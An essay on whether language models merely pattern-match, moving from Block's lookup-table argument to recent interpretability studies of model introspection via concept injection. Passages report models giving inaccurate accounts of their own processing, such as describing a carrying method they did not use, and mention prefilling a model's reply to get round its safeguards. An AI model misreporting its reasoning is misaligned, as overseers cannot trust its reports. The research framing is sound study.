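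### Aunt Bertha on tape

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Millière and Buckner note that language models now reliably pass short versions of it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the view, which grew out of this test, that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all.

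Block's counterexample is a machine that can keep up a conversation for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists every one in which the second party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine works like this:

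1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", although the view he was attacking counts it as intelligent because it always replies sensibly. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence of his own intelligence.

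Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, and calls this view psychologism. Psychologism allows intelligent beings to think differently from humans. Suppose we met Martians who wrote papers and made films as good as ours, and then learned that their minds worked quite differently. Block says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism rules out only some ways of producing behaviour, such as searching a list that someone else wrote.

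Both sides of the debate about language models rely on something like psychologism. A critic who says that a model gets good answers in the wrong way assumes that how it gets them matters, and so does anyone who replies by pointing to the model's internal states.

### Too big to build

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many possible conversations. Block starts from an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe.

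Block replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable machine can refute such a view. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) reports Copeland and Proudfoot's answer that Turing never meant to define thinking. Turing may have claimed only that any machine that passes the test in the real world thinks, and a machine that could not exist in the real world is not a counterexample to that claim.

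Others have tried to exclude the machine by requiring a program to be of reasonable size or to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block replies that anyone who adds such a requirement has accepted psychologism, because the requirement is a condition on what happens inside the program.

McDermott raises a different objection by supposing that scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, and that an automatic procedure converts it into a table of all its possible replies. He argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credit the program with, since the table is only an optimized version of it. Even if he is right about intelligence, his example supports the point about mechanisms, because the program works out each reply and the table only retrieves it, yet no judge could tell them apart by talking to them.

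The size of the table does let us tell, without looking inside a real language model, that the model doesn't contain a complete list of replies. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, to be assumed until evidence refutes it. They say large models have 10¹⁰ to 10¹² trainable numbers. Even if each number could store a whole conversation, a model would hold at most one in 10¹⁴⁸⁸ of the conversations on Block's list.

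Block mentions one of the many remaining possibilities, a less demanding design that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words and ranked them, with "father" above "everybody". If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program was only about 200 lines long, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A serious sceptic about language models has something like this hybrid in mind, on a vastly larger scale.

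### A map, a rule of thumb or trial and error

Yetman makes a similar point with a more ordinary case. Maha is driving home from work on a route she knows by heart when her partner calls and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she gets there and brings the children home.

The obvious explanation is that she used a map, on her phone or in her head. But she could also have tried one road after another until she found the school, or followed a rule of thumb that happens to work in her neighbourhood, such as taking every right turn. And if she turns right out of habit whenever she is lost, her driving fits the rule even though she doesn't represent it.

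If Maha had failed to reach the school, that wouldn't show she had no map. Her map might have contained a small mistake, or construction might have blocked every route. Psychologists and linguists describe this with Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between performance, which is what someone does, and competence, which is the underlying knowledge that explains an ability. Good performance can occur without competence, and vice versa.

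Yetman concludes that no behaviour is diagnostic of a representation. This is right if "diagnostic" means conclusive, but behaviour can still be strong evidence. If Maha took the shortest route on her first attempt, she almost certainly didn't try every road. If someone then closed a street and she took the next shortest route, the right-turn rule would be a poor explanation too. Well-chosen tests can eliminate one explanation after another, but they can't leave only one, because someone who had memorized exactly the tested routes would also pass.

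### What brittle failures show

Critics often argue from brittleness, the tendency of models to fail at slightly changed versions of problems they can solve. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare such a model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorized the answers. Similarly, if a model fails at tasks that some ability would be enough to solve, that ability becomes a worse explanation of the model's successes.

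How much a failure counts against a model depends on why the model failed. Language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive this word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception. The mistake therefore tells us little about whether the model can count.

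The kind of error a model makes can reveal more about its mechanism than how often it goes wrong. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother had died in the crash. A confused model could have made many different mistakes, but this one is the right answer to the original riddle, which suggests that the familiar wording triggered a learned answer.

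Still, this is evidence about how the model answered one riddle, and people make similar mistakes. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. This doesn't show that they don't know the story, because they will say "Noah" when asked who built the Ark. To excuse a model's mistake as a slip, we need the same kind of separate evidence that the model has the ability, because otherwise we could excuse every failure.

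Successes pose a corresponding problem. If a test only changes the names in a well-known puzzle, a model may pass because it has seen the original. Grzankowski and colleagues say that sceptics should be able to specify how new a problem must be, and that nobody has a clear answer. The same demand applies to people who cite successes as evidence of reasoning.

### A proof nobody had written

When a model solves a previously unsolved problem, we at least know that it didn't retrieve a stored solution. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. With unit spacing, a row of 100 points has 99 such pairs and a ten-by-ten grid has 180. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts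 the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

Something must have guided the model towards promising steps. There are far too many possible texts, almost none of which prove anything, for it to have succeeded by blind trial and error.

A language model that produces a valid proof may have worked out which features of the problem mattered, or it may have retrieved techniques that had worked on similar problems and combined them until one combination worked. The proof is valid either way, so we can't determine which happened by checking it. Human mathematicians also rely on remembered techniques, but we can't infer from this how the model used them.

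A critic can still call all this pattern matching, but the label no longer implies much of a limit on what models can do if it covers settling a question that had been open for 80 years.

### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we need to explain any information-processing system at three levels. Take the machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a stored table:

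- At the computational level, we say what problem it solves. It finds the product of any two numbers from 1 to 12.
- At the algorithmic level, we say how it solves the problem, including what it represents and what steps it takes. It finds the row for the first number and the column for the second, and reads off the entry.
- At the implementation level, we say what physically carries out these steps, such as gears or a computer chip.

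Knowing the answer at one level of description doesn't tell us the answers at the others. A device that finds 7 × 8 by adding up seven eights solves the same problem as one that uses a different algorithm, and an engineer could build either device from gears or chips.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Kelly applies these levels to language models. We know the problem they are trained to solve, which is predicting the next token, and we know the hardware and the arithmetic that runs on it. We know much less about the algorithm in between. Kelly argues that "pattern matching" is a reasonable description of the training objective but gives almost no information about the algorithm. It is like describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

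Kelly thinks research has already found enough organization inside language models to show there is an algorithm to describe. But so far it has explained only particular mechanisms on particular tasks. Kelly compares a list of these mechanisms to a parts list for an engine, since neither is a theory of the whole.

This explains how a critic and a defender can both be right about the same model if one means its training and the other its mechanisms. But Kelly's description of the training objective gives the label too much credit. Training rewards a model for giving the next token a high probability, however it does so. After "2 + 2 =", a model gets the same reward for "4" whether it has memorized the answer or adds the numbers. Matching is one way to predict and adding is another, so "pattern matching" is more naturally a claim about the algorithm a model uses, and that claim could be true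 or false.

### Hammers and strings

The step from "trained to predict tokens" to "only predicts tokens" is one case of the redescription fallacy. More generally, the fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some ability because we can describe its operations in plainer terms. Millière and Buckner point out that by the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. Applied to reasoning, the argument needs three steps:

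1. A language model only multiplies matrices.
2. Nothing that only multiplies matrices can reason.
3. So a language model can't reason.

People who argue like this usually leave out the second step, which is to show that a system of the kind described can't have the ability. As Millière and Buckner say, the argument is valid only with evidence for that step.

Researchers have proved that transformers can't solve certain problems without changes to their design or the way they run, but nobody has proved anything like this about reasoning in general. An untrained network that produces gibberish multiplies matrices just as much as the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, so matrix multiplication can't explain the difference between them.

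Block comes close to this fallacy with another imaginary machine, which predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Block thinks that when the machine imitates you doing philosophy, it isn't doing philosophy, because it is computing the paths of particles. But a brain can fire neurons and do philosophy at the same time, so we would need a further reason to think the machine can't do both. Block acknowledges that the case needs more discussion.

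### Arguments from training

Other critics argue that if training on text completely explains a model's answer, we don't need to suppose that the model reasoned. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better.

The claim that a model predicts text is often compatible with the claim that it reasons. A model trained to predict text has to continue sentences like "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", where predicting the next word is a logic problem. The model might solve it by reasoning or in some other way, and the fact that it learned from text rules out neither.

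The explanation from training is simpler but less informative. It fits any output after the fact, so it doesn't predict which problems a model will get right. If we suppose instead that a model can keep track of what people believe, we can predict that it will do well on new stories about people with false beliefs, and then test that prediction.

Sometimes a model's training undermines an explanation of its behaviour. A model trained on millions of descriptions of feelings could produce such descriptions whether or not it had any feelings. The training explains the descriptions well enough that they provide little evidence that the model has feelings.

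A stronger argument from history claims that the wrong kind of training makes an ability impossible. Bender and colleagues argued in the stochastic parrots paper that a language model's text can't be based on a model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write. Later training, which rewards answers that people prefer, could encourage this further. We can infer from a model's history which abilities would have been useful during training, but we have to examine the trained model to find out which ones it acquired.

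### Are brains pattern matchers too?

Defenders of language models often reply that brains match patterns too. A neuron adds up signals from other neurons and fires if the total is high enough. If a low-level description like that showed that models can't reason, it would show that people can't either. This is a good answer to the redescription fallacy, but it isn't evidence that models reason.

A more interesting comparison is with people. Grzankowski and colleagues note that people's scores on cognitive tests depend heavily on past experience and on the wording of the task, and they cite work on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because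 an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing the 4.

Now suppose that each card shows either the drink or the age of one of four people in a bar: beer, cola, 25 and 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see immediately that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two puzzles have the same logical form, so people's success must depend partly on what the puzzle is about. Psychologists call this a content effect, and Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in language models too.

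Content effects are therefore poor evidence that models can't reason, because people who can reason show them too. But these effects don't show that models and people reason in the same way, since the same error can have different causes. A child and a calculator may both get a sum wrong, the child because she forgot to carry a one and the calculator because a key is stuck.

Some people also conclude that if brains are pattern matchers too, the charge against models is empty. Whether this follows depends on what "pattern matcher" means. If the term covers anything that adds up weighted signals, it applies to both brains and models and gives no information about how either thinks.

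If "pattern matching" means looking up stored replies, it is false of people. Block considers the objection that humans might turn out to work like a machine that looks up its replies in a list, and answers that common sense and experimental psychology both count heavily against this. If the label means retrieving whatever resembles the input, it probably fits someone who says that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, when it was Noah, but it doesn't fit the same person working through an unfamiliar proof line by line. So once the label has a definite meaning, it applies to some human thinking but not all, and the same may be true of models.

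### A claim that could be true

Sceptics have a stronger case when they use "pattern matching" to make a specific claim about the algorithm a model uses, such as that models only interpolate between their training examples. Grzankowski and colleagues, who reject most arguments for scepticism, agree that the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching has testable consequences. If a model solves problems that way, small changes to the problems should make it perform worse.

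Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, develop a sceptical view of this kind about abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. For example, if you come home and the lawn is wet, you might conclude that it rained. When there are several possible explanations, you can compare them and accept the best one.

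Language models often seem to perform abduction. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model might mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then say that the battery is the more likely cause. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model has learned what people write about cars in cold weather, including their habit of ending with the most likely cause, and hasn't weighed the possibilities itself. On this view, language models have a "stochastic" core, meaning that they produce words according to learned probabilities, and they only appear to perform abduction.

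As support, Floridi and colleagues point out that models invent sources, offer explanations when they should admit ignorance, and can fail when someone slightly changes a problem. They think models can suggest hypotheses but don't test them against reality unless other tools help. This is a useful warning for anyone who relies on a model's explanation of a medical symptom.

But a stochastic core doesn't rule out abduction. Floridi and colleagues mention computer programs that diagnose diseases by calculating which explanation of the symptoms is most probable, and they accept that this amounts to inferring the best explanation. They would reply that such a program assigns probabilities to diseases, while a language model assigns them to words. A language model might still arrive at its probabilities for words by first comparing possible causes, and we have to look inside it to find out whether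 it does.

They also claim that language models generate text without reference to a model of the world. This is a claim about the models' internal states. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows that a system trained only to predict sequences can represent what those sequences are about, but it doesn't follow that a chatbot has a model of car engines.

Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that newer models reason before they answer. They reply that GPT-5.1 is still a token-completion model, since its hidden reasoning also consists of tokens. This is true, but it doesn't explain how the model selects those tokens. Someone who solves an equation on paper also writes one symbol after another. Floridi and colleagues add that if future models included a special component for abduction, this would only confirm that today's models lack it. If they treat every improvement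 this way, no future success could count against their view.

Their claim about small changes is easier to test. They expect people to adapt when a puzzle has an unfamiliar twist, and models to fail. Many of the failures they cite come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Disguising the names in planning puzzles made GPT-4's performance collapse but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro's only a little, so the prediction fails on this test as a general claim about today's best models. It may still hold for other tasks and weaker models, and the riddle about the surgeon suggests that it was once true of some answers from good models.

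*Deflating Deflationism* has its own weakness, because its approach would credit Block's machine with a mind until someone opened it and found the stored answers. Grzankowski and colleagues begin from the idea that if something converses coherently and seems to know things, we should assume it has a mind until we find a reason not to. They think science can supply such reasons, and they exclude systems that give canned answers to simple questions. But all the answers on Block's list are canned, and no judge could tell this from the conversation.

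## Models' reports about their own internal states

When a language model describes its own state, a sceptic can say that it is repeating how people talk about themselves, and sometimes that is clearly right. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry a one when it adds 36 and 59, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

A model's report about its internal state is harder to dismiss as pattern matching if the report changes when that state changes but the visible text stays the same. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments of this kind, in which a model can't succeed by matching the text.

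### The same text with a different state

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied a method called concept injection to nine versions of Claude. For example, to find a direction for "bread", he recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the bread direction to the activations while the model read the question and answered, and on control trials he added nothing.

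Lindsey used the same prompt whether or not a thought had been injected, so a system that relied only on the prompt would report an injected thought equally often in both cases. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 control trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is far below 20%, so the model's reports did not depend on the prompt alone.

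A reply counted as a success only if it reported the injected thought before mentioning the concept. Otherwise the model could have noticed a strange word in its own answer and inferred the injection from it. This happened with some injections in later layers. In one case Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, inserted "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail. After an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Only Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did this well, and models that had only been pretrained did no better than chance. When the question was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of the experiment, only two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

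Keeping the text fixed matters because other tests of self-knowledge can be solved from the text alone. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model. In another version, they made the labels arbitrary so that a sentence's meaning no longer helped, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

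### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey calls a model's description of its own state introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: before reporting the state, the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and doesn't just translate the state into words.

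The last criterion excludes reports that are accurate, grounded and internal even though the model has registered nothing about itself. Suppose researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" only because that word has become the most likely one. Lindsey's yes-or-no question is meant to avoid this problem, since making a model more likely to say "bread" does not in itself make it more likely to say "yes".

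The successful trials meet the first three criteria, at least for the presence of a thought and its topic. Nobody has checked the other details in the model's reports, such as the description of a thought as "overly intense", and they may be made up. Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is better evidence that a model uses its earlier states. He asked Claude which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote Claude's answer himself, for instance "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the bread direction while Claude was reading the sentence, it called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the direction after the word had appeared had no such effect. Claude's claim to have meant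 the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it, but an internal state that produces a predictable mistake meets Harding's condition about error. The idea that Claude only reread the conversation also can't explain why the same conversation led to opposite answers.

### Answering with a number

Naming the concept is the weakest part of these reports. Adding the bread direction makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, designed an experiment on the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that removes this shortcut:

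1. They wrote the first exchange of a conversation in advance, including the model's reply, and injected a concept only while the model processed that exchange.
2. They stopped the injection and added a second message, which asked about it. The model could still draw on the altered states, because attention reads stored results from earlier tokens.
3. They measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular answer.

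The transcript was therefore identical with and without the injection, and nothing was disturbing the model while it processed the question. With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how information about earlier states could reach later ones, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The explanation alone can't produce this difference, because the prompt included it in both cases.

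To test whether the model could identify the injected concept, the researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They shuffled the list each time, so "truth" might be 4 in one list and 7 in the next. If the injection had only made the model more likely to say "truth", it would not have raised the probability of 4 relative to 7. To favour the right number, the model has to connect what remains of the injected state with an entry in that particular list.

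With the best of 24 prompts, the model's digits carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. That is slightly more than the 1.58 bits or so gained by narrowing nine concepts down to three. The model almost always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread". The researchers read these digits from a layer just before the end of the model, and the signal faded before it reached the output.

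A model could still pass in a fairly simple way. The word "truth" appears in the list, so if some trace of the injected direction survives, attention could match the trace with that entry and pick up the number next to it, much as an induction head finds an earlier copy of a word. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that such results show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their data, the digits were most informative under a prompt where the model could not tell at all whether there had been an injection.

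### A gate and a router

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues traced how a model produces this kind of report. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the altered word or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had not yet written anything it could read back.

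Averaged over several kinds of labels, Qwen3-4B named the right position 54% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. Guessing among the positions would give 10%. Without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time, respectively. The researchers had picked concepts that worked well in earlier trials, so these rates are not typical of arbitrary concepts.

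Two small groups of attention heads account for much of how the models report an injection's position. The 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. In the clearest test, the researchers took a run without any injection and copied in gate-head outputs from an injection at one word and router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the word from the router-head injection in 38 to 40% of cases and the word from the gate-head injection in 3 to 5%. When the researchers instead restored the gate heads to normal in a run with an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even though the router heads still carried a position.

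Zou and colleagues take this as support for the fourth criterion. A model can have the position available and still not report it, so the report is not a direct translation of the disturbance into a label. This is a real finding about the mechanism, but simple devices can have the same structure. In a burglar alarm, one circuit registers which window is open and a separate switch determines whether the panel shows it, yet the alarm doesn't represent its states as its own.

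Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found something similar when they asked Gemma 3 27B Lindsey's question. Certain features push the model towards "no" by default, and an injection weakens them through a great many other features, each contributing a little. When the researchers restored the strongest "no" features to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

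The researchers also looked at when this ability arises, using saved copies of OLMo from different stages of training. After training to imitate example answers, OLMo reported injected thoughts more often without an injection than with one. It became reliable only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. This is evidence against the idea that such reports just copy how people talk, because imitation alone led OLMo to make the reports but not to make them accurately. Some of the denials may also be learned ways of talking. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%.

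### Saying yes to everything

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" whatever the question, and that is all it does in Llama 3.1 8B. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that a strong injection in the first layer raised the model's score for "yes" over "no" by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

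Lindsey had run the same check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald repeated his experiment on two of the largest open models, with mixed results. Under one strong injection, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29% of its coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain all of those reports. But with injections at many other layers, it answered "yes" just as often when the question was about a different model.

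Asking the model which of ten sentences received the injection avoids the problem of a bias toward answering "yes". Hahami and colleagues' Llama model failed the yes-or-no test but identified the altered sentence up to 88% of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities depended on injecting in the early layers.

A model's ability to locate a disturbance in its own activations is less impressive than it sounds, because the location is easy to read from the network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, using OLMo's activations. Early in OLMo's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while OLMo's own answers were at chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1%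 of the time and OLMo 89.6%. The probe did better than chance even on networks with random weights. So the network's structure carries the signal without any training, and OLMo had to learn to connect that signal with an answer. It could do this without any broader ability to inspect its own processing.

### Something odd, probably an apple

A critic can explain many successes with two simple mechanisms, one that detects that the current state is unusual and one that guesses a concept, with help from the injection itself. Lederman and Mahowald's results fit this explanation well. Across 821 concepts, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", regardless of which concept was injected.

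Wrong guesses also came earlier in the replies than right ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Apparently the model detects that something has happened and identifies it only later, under the continuing influence of the injection. Lederman and Mahowald still call this introspection. They compare it with a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up the content of what they report about themselves.

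Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect an intervention on their activations or just an unusual state. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. This might be because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. But when the researchers added the option of attributing the effect to the text, the models still could not tell injection from prompting. Llama tended to report an injection, and Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened.

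Zou and colleagues found evidence against an all-purpose detector of unusual states. When they injected random directions of the same size as their concept vectors, the models reported a position about as often as with no injection. But in Rubin and colleagues' main test, half of the injections were random directions, and OLMo was right 89.6% of the time overall, so it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. What triggers a report evidently varies with the model and the task.

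Whether detecting an unusual internal state counts as introspection depends partly on how introspection is defined. That question matters less for the charge that models only match patterns in text, because a model that detects such a state is responding to something in its activations that its input text doesn't reveal.

### Reports without an injection

Lindsey also acknowledges that injected states are unnatural. Models don't encounter them in training, so if models can detect them, the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose, and Lindsey doesn't say which. The experiment in which Claude disowned the word "bread" is closer to normal use, because users sometimes write part of a model's reply themselves to get around its safeguards. Lindsey suggests that comparing a reply with earlier internal states could help a model notice this. That comparison probably uses a different mechanism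 from the detection of injected thoughts, because injections affected it most at an earlier layer than the one where detection worked best.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested models' self-reports without injections, in a study that Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between flats or holidays. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers then asked the model how much each attribute counted, in separate conversations where it had no record of its choices to consult. Its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that governed its choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights, so common sense about what people want doesn't explain the result.

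But training may have stored facts about these preferences along with the preferences themselves. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model could then have recalled a fact about itself without examining how it was making a choice.

### A machine that reports its register

The machine that multiplies by looking up a stored table can also report on itself if it has a second table of 12 sentences, from "My register holds 1" to "My register holds 12", and prints the one that matches its register. If someone enters 7 × 8 and then changes the register to 9, the machine prints "My register holds 9". This report is accurate, and it depends on the register's state without depending on anything the machine has already printed. If the machine had matched a sentence to the problem as entered, it would have printed the wrong one. Yet the machine only looks up a sentence, and it has no further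 state that represents the fact that its register holds 9.

Singh and colleagues make the same point with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule could be very reliable without representing the activations as anything, let alone as its own. They add that nobody calls it introspection when a model labels a review as positive or negative, though that also involves reading internal states.

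The experiments therefore rule out the explanation that the model produced its successful reports by matching only the visible text, but it could still have learned a mapping from internal states to words. Training could have linked unusual states with talk of something being odd, as it linked the state for Texas with "Austin", and such a link would be content-specific.

A fixed list matching states to words can't explain all the results, though. Zou and colleagues also shuffled their labels, so that the fourth word might be labeled 8, and all three models still did clearly better than chance. With shuffled labels, the right answer depends on the prompt as well as the state, and the model has to find the altered word's label. That takes a more general procedure, but a model also needs this procedure for finding labels to answer ordinary questions about a text.

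Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would better support the fourth criterion. A state that stands for "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should also use it for other purposes, such as being more cautious about its answers. Finally, the state should be distinct from simpler cues, so that unusually large activations don't trigger it when nobody has intervened. The random directions show that size alone doesn't trigger reports in the models Zou and colleagues studied, but nobody has yet tested whether the gate heads also contribute to reports that a model makes without being asked.
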